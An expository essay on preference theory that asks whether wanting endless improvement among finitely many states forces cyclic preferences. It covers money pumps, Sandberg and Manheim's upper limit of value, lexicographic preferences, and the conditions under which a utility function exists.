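# Endless improvement, cyclic preferences and the absence of a best state

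## Preference orders and what counts as a best state

A preference order is a person's ranking of the ways things could be. Philosophers and economists study these rankings to work out when a person's wants are consistent. Suppose that any life, however good, could be slightly better, with one more friend or one more healthy year. Then there would be no best life, and the puzzle is whether it is incoherent to want a better life no matter how good a life is.

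Some people argue that if a series of improvements has no last step, the person must at some point prefer an earlier state to a later one, even though she reached the later one only by improvements. On this view, nobody with coherent preferences can treat goods as unlimited. Others reply that the improvements can go on forever without such a reversal, much as the whole numbers keep increasing. A third group accepts cyclic preferences and sees little wrong with them.

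The idea that goodness might have no maximum is old. Gaunilo, an eleventh-century monk, objected that the reasoning in Anselm's proof of God's existence would also prove that a greatest possible island exists. Anselm answered, as Brown and Nagasawa recount in *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2005), that there need not be a greatest island, because the things that make an island great (palm trees, coconuts, smooth sand) have no maximum. Economists have a version of the idea in monotone preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines as always preferring a larger bundle of goods to a smaller bundle of the same goods. Real people's preferences fit this definition only over a limited range. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, grant that more blueberries are better, but only until the volume becomes absurd.

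### Ranking states

Suppose Ruth is deciding where to live. A state is one complete way things could be arranged, so it includes where she lives and everything else she cares about, such as her bank balance. Consider four states that differ only in where she lives. In A she lives by the sea, in B by a lake, in C in a village and in D in a city.

A ≻ B means that Ruth strictly prefers state A to state B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. If A ≻ B, then she does not strictly prefer B to A, and she is not indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists these rules as part of what the words mean, rather than as requirements of rationality. They imply that Ruth cannot strictly prefer a state to itself.

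All the comparisons are made at one moment. Ruth may prefer the sea to the lake this year and change her mind after a wet winter without being inconsistent. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, handle such cases by treating the house this year and the same house next year as different alternatives. Ruth can also rank histories, which are whole sequences of states over time, just as she ranks single states.

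A person's preferences are complete if, for every two states, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means ranking the two equally, which is different from being unable to compare them. She may be unable to say, for example, whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in making a weaker demand, that a person be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking any of the other rules.

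### Transitivity and cycles

Transitivity gets the most attention among those other rules. Ruth's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. They contain a cycle if a chain of strict preferences returns to its starting point, as in A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. They are acyclic if they contain no cycle of any length.

Transitivity rules out cycles of strict preference. Suppose that Ruth's preferences are transitive and yet A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Since A ≻ B and B ≻ C, transitivity gives A ≻ C. But she also has C ≻ A, and she cannot strictly prefer each of two states to the other. The same argument rules out longer cycles. A₁ ≻ A₂ and A₂ ≻ A₃ give A₁ ≻ A₃, adding A₃ ≻ A₄ gives A₁ ≻ A₄, and so on up to A₁ ≻ Aₙ, which contradicts the last preference in the cycle, Aₙ ≻ A₁.

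Acyclic preferences need not be transitive. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Her preferences are not transitive, but they are acyclic because she does not prefer C to A. Acyclicity is therefore the weaker condition, and showing that cyclic preferences are irrational does not show that rational preferences must be transitive.

Indifference can also fail to be transitive without any cycle in strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet prefers the first cup to the last. Nothing in the example makes her strict preferences cyclic.

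### What "best" means

Here, a state is best if Ruth strictly prefers no available state to it. Mathematicians call such a state a maximal element. In ordinary speech "best" often means something stronger, and the difference matters when states are tied or cannot be compared. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between A and B and prefers both to C and D. She then prefers no state to all the others, so none is "strictly best" in Brown and Nagasawa's terms, but A and B are both "weakly best" because nothing is better than either. Suppose instead that she cannot compare A with B. Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other and maximal if it is not worse than any other. A and B are then both maximal, but neither is optimal. When preferences are complete, Sen's two notions pick out the same states.

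The undemanding sense is the right one for this subject because, if there is no best state even in that sense, neither a tie nor Ruth's indecision can explain its absence.

A best state can be missing because preferences form a cycle or because the available states improve without end. If A, B and C are the only houses on offer and A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, then whichever house Ruth considers, she prefers another. In an endless improvement, she strictly prefers each state in an infinite series to the one before, and no available state ranks above the whole series. Brown and Nagasawa find this easy to imagine for possible worlds, since we can take any world full of happy creatures and add a few more. They remark that the ranking here, unlike in a cycle, need not be intransitive. The argument that endless improvement forces a cycle contradicts that remark.

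### Numbers for preferences

A utility function gives each state a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B, with equal numbers for ties. Economists now use these numbers only to represent preferences, though they once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that explained why people preferred what they did. Cyclic preferences have no utility function, because A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) greater than itself. A complete ranking of finitely many states always has a utility function if strict preference and indifference are both transitive (infinite sets can need a further condition).

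A utility is ordinal if its numbers record only the order of the states. For A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, the numbers 5, 4, 2 and 0 work, and so do 10, 4, 2 and 0. Ordinal utility therefore cannot be used to weigh risks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with figures that fit the four houses. With the first set of numbers, an even chance of B or C averages 3 and an even chance of A or D averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. With the second set, the averages are 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better, even though the order of the states is the same.

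Choices under risk depend on how much better one state is than another. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a congressman, Wright, whose bill for federal aid to schools includes a clause denying money to districts that practise racial discrimination. Without the clause, the bill is practically certain to pass. With it, he gives the bill one chance in three. He likes the full bill best, then the weakened bill, then defeat, but he cannot decide whether to keep the clause from this ranking and the odds alone. If the weakened bill lies halfway between the other two, he can score the outcomes 2, 1 and 0. Keeping the clause is then worth a third of 2, or 2/3, and dropping it is worth 1. He should keep it only if the gap between the full and the weakened bill is more than twice the gap between the weakened bill and defeat.

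Cardinal utility records the size of the gaps between ranked options. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to find these gaps from a person's preferences among prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose Ruth ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and is indifferent between B for certain and a prospect with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C. If C is 0 and A is 1, B must be 3/4. If C is 1 and A is 5, B must be 4. The zero and the unit are a matter of convention, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio between the gaps is not. On both scales, the step from B up to A is a third of the step from C up to B.

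It makes sense to ask whether utility is bounded only if utility is cardinal. Utility is bounded if it never exceeds some fixed finite number, whether or not it reaches that number. Ordinal utility can always be relabelled to be bounded, because replacing every number u by u/(1 + |u|) keeps the order and puts all the values between −1 and 1. On a cardinal scale, the only permitted changes are moving the zero and stretching or shrinking the whole scale evenly, and neither can make an unbounded utility bounded.

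### Three claims about unlimited goods

Someone who says that goods are unlimited might mean that infinitely many states are possible. This claim does not involve anyone's preferences. Sandberg and Manheim deny it for the part of the universe that people can reach, arguing that matter there can be arranged in only finitely many ways.

Or the speaker might mean that there is no best state, in the sense that for every available state, Ruth strictly prefers some other available state. This claim concerns only the order of her preferences, so it doesn't require a cardinal scale or any other numbers.

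A third possible meaning is that utility is unbounded, so that for any number N, some state has a cardinal utility above N. If D has utility 0 and C has utility 1, this means that for every N there is a state X so good that Ruth would choose a gamble with a one-in-N chance of X, and D otherwise, over C for certain. If N is a billion, she would give up a sure life in the village for a one-in-a-billion chance of X, even though she would almost certainly end up in the city.

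These are separate claims, and an argument that establishes one of them needs further steps to establish another. Infinite utility is also a separate idea. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* considers a person who infinitely prefers a long and happy life to a sum of money. Such a life could still be a best state, with nothing preferred to it.

### The money pump

The standard argument against cyclic preferences uses a trading example. Suppose Ruth's preferences over three houses are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and she starts in A. A dealer offers her a series of swaps at a price of 1 each, which is low enough that she would rather pay it than stay in the house she likes less.

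| Swap | Ruth gives up | Ruth receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | 1 |
| Second | C | B | 2 |
| Third | B | A | 3 |

Ruth accepts the first swap because she prefers C to A, the second because she prefers B to C, and the third because she prefers A to B. She is back by the sea and 3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. Since states are complete, A with the money and A without it are different states, and Ruth prefers the one she started with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the pump assumes that the things traded can be combined with money, and that for each swap there is always some sum Ruth would pay, regardless of what she has already paid.

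Davidson and colleagues described a Mr. S., an example they said was inspired by Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher of two neighbouring ranks because the difference in salary is small, but he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor because the salary is higher. Each preference has a respectable reason, but together they form a cycle, so the department head can collect $25 a time for moving him round it.

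Philosophers take this as evidence of irrationality because the loss is certain and because Ruth ends up worse off by her own ranking, though she had no bad luck and didn't change her mind. Gustafsson (2022) adds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Critics dispute whether a person with foresight would make the trades, and what it would prove if she did. Cycles can also trouble people directly, without any story about dealers. Edward reports in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* that the statistician Leonard Savage felt much the same discomfort when he found a cycle in his own preferences as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs.

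Davidson and colleagues had a second objection to cyclic preferences, which doesn't depend on a dealer. They held that a rational choice selects an alternative to which the chooser prefers no other, and Ruth has no such alternative if she must choose among A, B and C all at once. But a person who faces an endless sequence of better and better options, with nothing ranked above them all, has no such alternative either, even if her preferences contain no cycle. Anyone who condemns cycles on this ground must also condemn endless improvement, or find a different account of rational choice.

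## The argument that endless improvement among finitely many states requires a cycle

Either a cycle or endless improvement can leave Ruth without a best state. But if only finitely many states are possible, endless improvement requires a cycle.

1. The possible states are finite in number.
2. For each possible state, there is another possible state that Ruth strictly prefers to it.
3. Therefore, Ruth's preferences contain a cycle.

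The numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction, because no published work seems to set it out in quite this way. The mathematics is standard, and several authors have published closely related arguments.

### The proof

Premise 2 guarantees that for any state, there is one that Ruth strictly prefers to it. So from any starting state, we can keep moving to a state she strictly prefers to the last. If there are N possible states, then after N moves we have made N + 1 stops, counting the starting point, so at least one state has come up twice. Ruth strictly prefers each stop to the one before it, so the stops from one visit to that state to the next form a cycle.

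Take Ruth's four houses, and start with D, the city. Suppose she prefers C to D, B to C and A to B. The walk has now used up all four states, but premise 2 requires her to prefer something to A as well. It can't be A itself, because nobody strictly prefers a state to itself. Nor can it be B, because she already prefers A to B. That leaves two possibilities:

- If she prefers C to A, the cycle is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The city is not part of it, so the walk never returns to its starting point.
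- If she prefers D to A, the cycle is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, which takes in all four houses.

The proof does not assume that Ruth's preferences are transitive or complete, or that numbers can represent them. It does not involve time either, since Ruth can make all the comparisons without leaving the city. If her preferences are transitive, they contain no cycles, so the two premises cannot both be true of her.

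The same argument shows that if there are finitely many possible states and Ruth's preferences are acyclic, at least one state is best. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, state a slightly stronger version, which they describe as well known and easy to prove: a person has a best option in every finite, non-empty set of options if and only if her preferences are acyclic. The "only if" part holds because a person whose preferences contain a cycle has no best option among the states in that cycle.

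A set of states that contains a cycle can still have a best state. Suppose Ruth prefers the sea house to the three others, and her preferences among those three form the cycle B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B. The sea house is still best. So the absence of a best state implies a cycle, but not the reverse.

A person whose preferences are not transitive but contain no cycles still has a best state. Nishimura and Ok point out that money-pump arguments do not count against her.

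Acyclic preferences over finitely many states also allow a full ranking. Ruth can put a best state at the top of a list and remove it from the set. The remaining states are still finite in number and free of cycles, so one of them is best among them and goes second, and she can continue until none are left. Computer scientists call this procedure topological sorting, and *Global preferential consistency for the topological sorting-based maximal spanning tree problem* (2012) states that it works on a finite set exactly when there is no cycle of strict preference. The list keeps all of Ruth's strict preferences, although it may put one of two tied states above the other. If she numbers the list from the bottom, no state gets a number higher than N.

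### Improvements that go round without a cyclic preference

The argument requires the same ranking at every step. If different people judge the steps, or one person judges them at different times, the improvements can form a cycle without anyone having cyclic preferences.

Game theorists study improvement paths, in which different players change strategy one at a time and each change benefits the player who makes it. If a game has finitely many combinations of strategies and no such path returns to its start, every path must end at a Nash equilibrium, a combination from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is the argument about best states applied to a group, and *The Buck-Passing Game* (2018) uses it. But many simple games have circular paths. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives an example with two players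 and four combinations of strategies.

| Who has just changed strategy | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (start) | 3 | 0 |
| Second player | 1 | 1 |
| First player | 2 | 2 |
| Second player | 0 | 3 |
| First player (back at the start) | 3 | 0 |

The second player gains by moving from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the first gains by moving from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3. Both players simply prefer higher payoffs to lower ones, so neither has cyclic preferences. The cycle arises because each player's gains come partly at the other's expense. A society could cycle in the same way, with every change making somebody better off, and this would not show that any member's preferences were incoherent.

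In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker describes how one person can move in a cycle among three baskets of goods. Her tastes depend on what she has recently consumed, so her ranking of the baskets changes with the one she is used to.

| Basket she is used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| B | C ≻ B ≻ A |
| C | A ≻ C ≻ B |

She starts with A and swaps it for B, which she prefers. Once she is used to B she prefers C, and once she is used to C she prefers A again. Every swap is an improvement by her tastes at the time, and three swaps bring her back to the start. But each of her three rankings is transitive and has a best basket. If she kept any one of them, she would make at most one more swap.

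The tastes in this example are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, meaning that if she prefers a new basket before switching to it, she still prefers it once she is used to it. Similarly, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris prefers Paris even more after moving there. The example shows that adaptive tastes alone do not prevent circles. Von Weizsäcker proves that they do prevent circles if, among other things, preferences are continuous and people want more of every good. Von Weizsäcker (2014) adds the converse in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, that if no series of improvements is circular, tastes must be adaptive.

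Premise 2 of the reconstructed argument therefore has to concern one person's preferences at one moment. A person who keeps finding something to improve over the years may have a different best state each year.

### Sandberg and Manheim's argument from ordering

The closest published argument about unlimited goods is Sandberg and Manheim's. They start from the premise that when someone must choose between two states, the one she chooses has the higher value for her, and her comparisons together put the states in order. They conclude that if there are finitely many states, the most preferred can be only finitely many steps above the least preferred. With N states, there are at most N − 1 steps.

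Sandberg and Manheim argue that the number of states is finite even though people keep inventing things, because only finitely many new goods can appear in the time the universe allows and matter has only finitely many arrangements. They add that the same atoms can belong to several valuable things at once, which makes the number of possible goods far larger but still finite. A simpler argument is that inventions add no states if a state is a complete way things could be arranged. A world with antibiotics was a possible arrangement of matter long before anyone discovered penicillin, and the discovery showed people how to reach it.

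Sandberg and Manheim conclude that value has a ceiling. Their conclusion can leave out cycles because they assume that a person's comparisons form an order. If Ruth prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her comparisons don't form an order, and it makes no sense to ask how many steps one state is above another. C is one step below B, but also two steps above it, by way of A.

Sandberg and Manheim consider someone who gives up on coherent preferences. In a footnote they call this response "obvious but ineffective", because a maximum utility is irrelevant to a person whose preferences are not coherent enough to have utilities. That is a fair reply about how much utility there can be, but it is less satisfying about whether someone can always want a better state, since she can if she is willing to cycle through the same states. The finite argument by itself shows only that there is either a ceiling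 or a cycle. Anyone who concludes that there is a ceiling needs a separate reason for rejecting cycles, such as the money pump.

Ruth might also object that she can always imagine something better. Perhaps she can, but premise 2 requires the better state to be possible. Suppose the best possible life for her is 130 healthy years by the sea, and she would rather have 131. Her wishes are unlimited and her preferences contain no cycle, but she still has a best possible state, because no possible state would give her the extra year.

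### Goods that are infinitely better than others

Another objection is that some goods are infinitely better than others, so no finite number can express their value. *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's post announcing the paper, discusses the common remark that human life is infinitely valuable. Manheim thinks economic evidence shows this is not literally true, but he accepts it for the sake of argument.

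Preferences like this are called lexicographic because they work the way dictionaries order words. Every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", whatever the later letters are. Now let A, B and C stand for three goods instead of Ruth's houses. Someone with lexicographic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C always chooses the bundle with more A, however much B and C she gives up. She looks at B only if the bundles contain equal amounts of A, and at C only if they also contain equal amounts of B.

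If all that matters is the order of the bundles, the objection fails at once. A finite collection of bundles in dictionary order has a first entry, just as a dictionary has a first word. Sandberg and Manheim say as much, but they also want to show that ordinary finite numbers can represent these preferences. They write N with a subscript for the amount of each good in a bundle, and M for the largest amount of any one good that the universe could hold. Their formula for the utility of a bundle is:

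U = N_C + N_B(M + 1) + N_A(M² + 1)

The weights are meant to make one unit of a better good outweigh everything the worse goods could add up to. The weight on B does this, since one unit of B scores M + 1 and C alone scores at most M. But the weight on A is too small. The table compares the printed weight on A with a weight of (M + 1)² when M is 1, so that a bundle contains at most one unit of each good.

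| Bundle | Score with M² + 1 | Score with (M + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| One A | 2 | 4 |
| One B and one C | 3 | 3 |
| One B | 2 | 2 |
| One C | 1 | 1 |

With the printed weight, A scores the same as B and less than B and C together, although a single A should outscore both. Larger values of M do not fix this if the universe can hold M units of each good. When M is 10, for example, one A scores 101 and ten units of B score 110.

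The weight (M + 1)² always works. The best bundle without any A contains M units of B and M units of C, and it scores M(M + 1) + M = M² + 2M, which is one less than (M + 1)². The amounts of the three goods behave like the digits of a number. When M is 9, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, so a bundle with 3 of A, 0 of B and 7 of C scores 307, while a bundle with only 2 of A scores at most 299. With n goods, the highest possible score is (M + 1)ⁿ − 1.

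The mistake does not affect Sandberg and Manheim's conclusion, because they need only some set of finite weights and the corrected weights are also finite. They multiply correctly in their own illustration. They estimate that the matter in the Milky Way could make about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas or 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. For someone who puts lives above bananas and bananas above blueberries, a life then needs to be worth only about 6 × 10⁸⁸ blueberries, the product of the two figures, which is less than a googol (10¹⁰⁰).

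There is also a general reason why some such formula must exist. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, cites the classical condition for a complete and transitive ranking to have a utility function, which is that some countable set of states (one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on) is dense in the order. This means that whenever a person prefers one state to another, some state in the set lies between them or is level with one of them. If there are only finitely many states, the set of all of them meets the condition, so lexicographic preferences can fail it only when there are infinitely many possible bundles.

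Even the corrected formula has limits. The weights depend on M, so if Ruth learned that the universe could hold more blueberries than she had thought, she might have to raise the number for a human life even if she cared no more about lives than before. And because the numbers only rank the bundles, she can't use them to weigh risks. Sandberg and Manheim deal with risk separately, by arguing that decisions should ignore probabilities below some tiny limit.

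### States that Ruth cannot compare

Perhaps Ruth cannot compare some states. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that this ever happens, agreeing with the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues against incomparability. But they think their conclusion holds either way. Someone who cannot compare bananas with blueberries can still prefer two blueberries to one, or two blueberries and a banana to one blueberry and a banana.

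They are right that there is still a ceiling, since the proof above doesn't require Ruth to compare every pair. If she can't compare A with B, the walk never moves from one to the other. But she may not have a single best state. Suppose she can have up to three pieces of fruit, each a banana or a blueberry, and prefers one bundle to another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other. There are ten bundles, counting the empty one. She can improve any bundle of fewer than three pieces by adding one, but she can't improve a bundle of three. The four bundles of three, from three bananas to three blueberries, are therefore all best, and she can't rank any of them against the others.

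The fewer comparisons she can make, the less it means for a state to be best. Nishimura and Ok mention the extreme case of a person who can't compare any two options. Every option is then maximal for her, even one that other people would think dreadful, because she prefers no other option to it.

The literature on God's choice among possible worlds allows for ties and incomparable worlds, but not for cycles. Kraay's *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse* (2010) lists three possibilities: exactly one best world, more than one world that none surpasses, or an infinite hierarchy of better and better worlds. If only finitely many worlds were possible, there could be no infinite hierarchy, so one of the other two would have to be true unless the ranking of worlds contained a cycle.

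### How high the ceiling is

The argument does not show how long improvement can continue, because a finite number of states can be as large as you like. Suppose that states differ only in 300 yes-or-no features, such as whether Ruth has a garden. There are then 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, states. If Ruth ranked them all without ties and climbed from the worst to the best at one step per second, she would need more than 10⁸² years. Even if every second of her life were better than the last, she would die very near the bottom of the ranking. Sometimes the limit on the number of steps is much lower. For instance, *The Buck-Passing Game* analyses a game in which players who keep choosing their best responses reach an equilibrium in quadratic time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than the square of the size of the game. But that result depends on the details of the game, and the finite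 argument provides no similar limit for people's lives.

The existence of a best state also doesn't mean that anyone will reach it. Sandberg and Manheim say there is no guarantee that people will reach the upper limit of value, or even approach it. The walk in the proof can move from any state to any other that Ruth prefers, but in real life some of those moves are impossible. She may be unable to afford a move to the sea, and every move she can afford may take her somewhere worse than the village. She would then stay in the village, even though it is not her best state.

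## The reply that endless improvement needs no cycle and no best state

The finite proof works because Ruth runs out of new states and has to return to an old one. With infinitely many possible states, she may never have to return. Suppose that for every whole number n, she could live by the sea for exactly n healthy years, with everything else the same. Call this state n. If she always prefers more years to fewer, she prefers state 2 to state 1, state 3 to state 2, and so on without end.

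These preferences are complete, because one of any two different whole numbers is larger. They are transitive, because if a is larger than b and b than c, then a is larger than c. They contain no cycle, because the number of years falls at every step of a chain such as 9 ≻ 5 ≻ 2, so the chain can't return to its start. There is no best state, because she prefers n + 1 to n. The function u(n) = n is a utility function for her, since one state gets a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it.

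Ruth therefore satisfies premise 2, but the argument's conclusion is false of her. The argument is invalid without premise 1, that there are finitely many possible states, and Brown and Nagasawa were right that an endless improvement need not be intransitive. The example shows only that it is consistent to want another year however many one has, and leaves open whether anyone could live for a billion years.

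### Infinitely many states with a best one

An infinite set of states can still have a best one. Suppose a baker offers Ruth a whole cake, half a cake, a third, a quarter and so on, and she prefers bigger pieces. She has infinitely many options, and the whole cake is the best. There is no worst option, since there is always a smaller piece.

An endless ascent can even have a best state above it. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, set an exercise about a person who likes the number 8 best and otherwise prefers higher numbers to lower ones. She can move from 9 to 10 to 11 and so on forever, improving at every step, but 8 is still her best state. The function u(n) = n no longer represents her preferences, because 8 needs a higher utility than every other number. One solution is to give 8 a utility of 1 and every other n a utility of 1 − 1/n, which is always below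 1.

An ascending sequence alone therefore does not rule out a best state. A best state is missing only if, for every available state, inside the sequence or outside it, Ruth prefers some other available state to it.

### Endless improvement with bounded utility

Scoring n years as 1 − 1/n also fits Ruth's original preferences, in which more years are always better. One year scores 0, two years score 1/2 and a thousand score 999/1000. The scores keep rising but never reach 1, so her utility is bounded even though she has no best state.

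If a person has no best state, an ordinal utility for her preferences can be bounded or unbounded above. The formula u/(1 + |u|) from earlier puts any ordinal utility between fixed limits. If a utility is bounded above, let s be the lowest number that it never exceeds. Replacing u with 1/(s − u) then keeps the order of the states and makes the numbers grow without limit. With s = 1, for example, this turns 1 − 1/n back into n. If there is a best state, every utility function has a maximum, because no other state can have a higher number.

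The difference between bounded and unbounded utility matters only if the numbers do more than record an order, as they do when they guide choices under risk. Suppose Ruth must choose between 2 years for certain and a gamble that gives her N years if she wins and 1 year if she loses. With u(n) = n, she accepts a one-in-a-million chance of winning if N is greater than 1,000,001. With u(n) = 1 − 1/n, she refuses any gamble with a chance of winning of 1/2 or less, no matter how large N is. (Unbounded cardinal utility causes further trouble when a prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes.)

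Utility numbers can also get their meaning from how they add. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, studies when the utility of a whole is the sum of the utilities of its parts. Rescaling the numbers with the formula u/(1 + |u|) breaks this relation. If two parts are worth 1 each and the whole is worth 2, the rescaled parts are worth 1/2 each, which add up to 1, but the rescaled whole is worth only 2/3.

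If utilities add up, Ruth's trade-offs show whether her utility is bounded. Suppose her states also differ in whether she has a dog, and her utility is v(n) for n years, plus a fixed amount d if she has a dog.

- Suppose first that she would always give up the dog for exactly one more year, so that she is indifferent between n years with a dog and n + 1 years without. Then v(n + 1) = v(n) + d. Every year adds the same amount, and v grows without limit.
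- Now suppose that v(n) = 1 − 1/n and d = 1/4. Four years with a dog score 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, and no number of years without a dog scores that much. Once she has four years, she will not give up the dog for any number of extra years.

In general, v is unbounded exactly when, however many years she already has, some number of extra years would make up for losing the dog. This is a fact about her preferences, so relabelling the states can't change it.

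Fishburn also discusses direct comparisons of strength, in which a person judges whether the difference between two alternatives is smaller than, equal to or greater than the difference between two others. If Ruth judges every additional year to be as large a step as the one from 1 to 2 years, a utility that respects her judgments must be unbounded.

### What "well-ordered" means

A well-ordered ranking need not have a top. In mathematics, an order is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has a least element. The natural numbers are well-ordered (the even numbers above 100, for instance, have the least element 102), but there is no greatest natural number. Ruth's ranking of lives by their length is therefore well-ordered, with a worst state and no best one.

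Well-ordering rules out an endless descent. If Ruth starts at state n and keeps moving to worse states, she can make at most n − 1 moves. To rule out an endless ascent, we would need the opposite property, that every non-empty subset has a greatest element. But someone who says that coherent preferences must have this property is assuming that endless improvement is incoherent, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

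Coherent preferences need not be well-ordered either. The positive fractions have no least element, because half of any positive fraction is a smaller one. But a person who prefers larger fractions to smaller ones has complete and transitive preferences, and each fraction can serve as its own utility.

Another of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises describes a well-ordered ranking with two endless ascents. A person prefers every even number to every odd number, and prefers the higher of two evens or two odds. From worst to best, her ranking is 1, 3, 5, ..., 2, 4, 6, and so on. Ruth's ranking would have the same structure if she preferred any life with a dog to any life without one, and more years to fewer when the lives were otherwise alike. However many years she added to a life without a dog, she would still prefer one year with a dog.

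No utility function with whole-number values represents the ranking of evens and odds. The value of 2 would have to be above the rising values of 1, 3, 5 and all the other odds, but only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two. If we allow fractions, we can represent the ranking by giving each odd n the value 1 − 1/n and each even n the value n.

The same method extends Sandberg and Manheim's treatment of goods that are infinitely better than others. Their weights depend on M, the largest possible amount of any one good. If Ruth's years have no maximum and each year counts for 1, enough years will outweigh any finite weight on the dog. But if n years count for 1 − 1/n, a weight of 1 on the dog outweighs any number of years, because a life without a dog scores less than 1 and a life with one scores at least 1.

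### When a utility function exists

A complete and transitive ranking always has a utility function if the states are countable, meaning that we can put them in a list. Fishburn proves this by giving each state a number in list order. The first state gets 0. If the mth state is better than all the earlier ones, it gets m, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets −m. If it is exactly as good as an earlier state, it gets the same number. If it falls between two earlier states, it gets a fraction between their numbers, which always exists because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. For the ranking of evens and odds, 1 gets 0, 2 gets 2, 3 can get 1 because it falls between them, 4 gets 4, and 5 can get 3/2.

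If the states are too numerous to list, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function. One exists if and only if some countable set of states is also dense in the order, a classical condition that Mandler cites. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, notes that the modern proof rests on a theorem of Georg Cantor about ordered sets. Larger-is-better preferences over the real numbers meet the condition, since the fractions are countable and there is one between any two real numbers. Fishburn regrets that the condition has no simple intuitive interpretation.

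Gerard Debreu found a more intuitive condition, continuity, that is sufficient for bundles of goods that can be divided as finely as we like. Preferences are continuous if, whenever Ruth prefers A to B, she also prefers any bundle close enough to A over any bundle close enough to B. Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over such bundles can be represented by a continuous utility function.

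Lexicographic preferences are the standard example of preferences with no utility function, and Osborne and Rubinstein credit it to Debreu. Suppose Ruth can have any amount of wine from 0 to 1 litre and any amount of cheese from 0 to 1 kilo. She ranks the bundles in dictionary order, wine first and then cheese. Suppose a utility function u represents these preferences.

1. For each amount of wine x, she prefers x with a kilo of cheese to x with no cheese. So there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1), and the gap contains at least one fraction.
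2. If y is more wine than x, she prefers y with no cheese to x with a kilo of cheese. So the gap for y lies wholly above the gap for x, and the two gaps contain different fractions.
3. Each amount of wine therefore has a fraction of its own. But fractions are countable and, as Cantor proved, the numbers from 0 to 1 are not, so there are too few fractions to go round.

This is a contradiction, so there is no such function. The example depends on there being uncountably many amounts of wine. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many states always has a utility function, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is mistaken when it cites Debreu's example to show that such a ranking can lack one.

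Fishburn gives a similar example with only one quantity. A person ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, and prefers the positive number to the negative one when the distances are equal. A utility function would need a separate gap between the values of each pair, such as −0.3 and 0.3, and again there are too many gaps. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (1989), Varma criticises finance textbooks, including one by Fama and Miller, for saying that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function.

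Ruth's ranking of wine and cheese has no cycle, and its best bundle is a litre of wine with a kilo of cheese. Acyclic preferences can thus have a best state, a utility function, both or neither.

| Preferences | Best state? | Real-valued utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| More years are always better | No | Yes |
| 8 is best, otherwise higher numbers are better | Yes | Yes |
| Wine first, then cheese, up to 1 of each | Yes | No |
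| Wine first, then cheese, with no upper limit | No | No |

Ruth's lack of a utility function doesn't show that she is incoherent, since it results from requiring utilities to be real numbers. Rizza shows that lexicographic rankings like hers have utility functions if other values are allowed. A simple alternative is to describe each bundle by a pair of numbers, one for wine and one for cheese, and compare the pairs in dictionary order. Varma adds that for some rankings, even an infinite list of numbers for each state is not enough.

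### When an infinite set has a best state

Suppose Ruth is pouring herself wine and prefers more to less. If she can pour any amount from nothing up to and including a litre, her best option is the full litre. If she can pour any amount below a litre but not the full litre, she has no best option, because whatever amount she pours, she could have poured more. In mathematical notation, the first set of amounts is [0, 1] and the second is [0, 1), which differs only in leaving out 1.

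A set of amounts or bundles of goods is compact if it stays within some finite limit and contains every point that its members approach. The set [0, 1] is compact, but [0, 1) is not, because its members approach 1, which it does not contain. The set of whole numbers is not compact either, because it has no upper limit.

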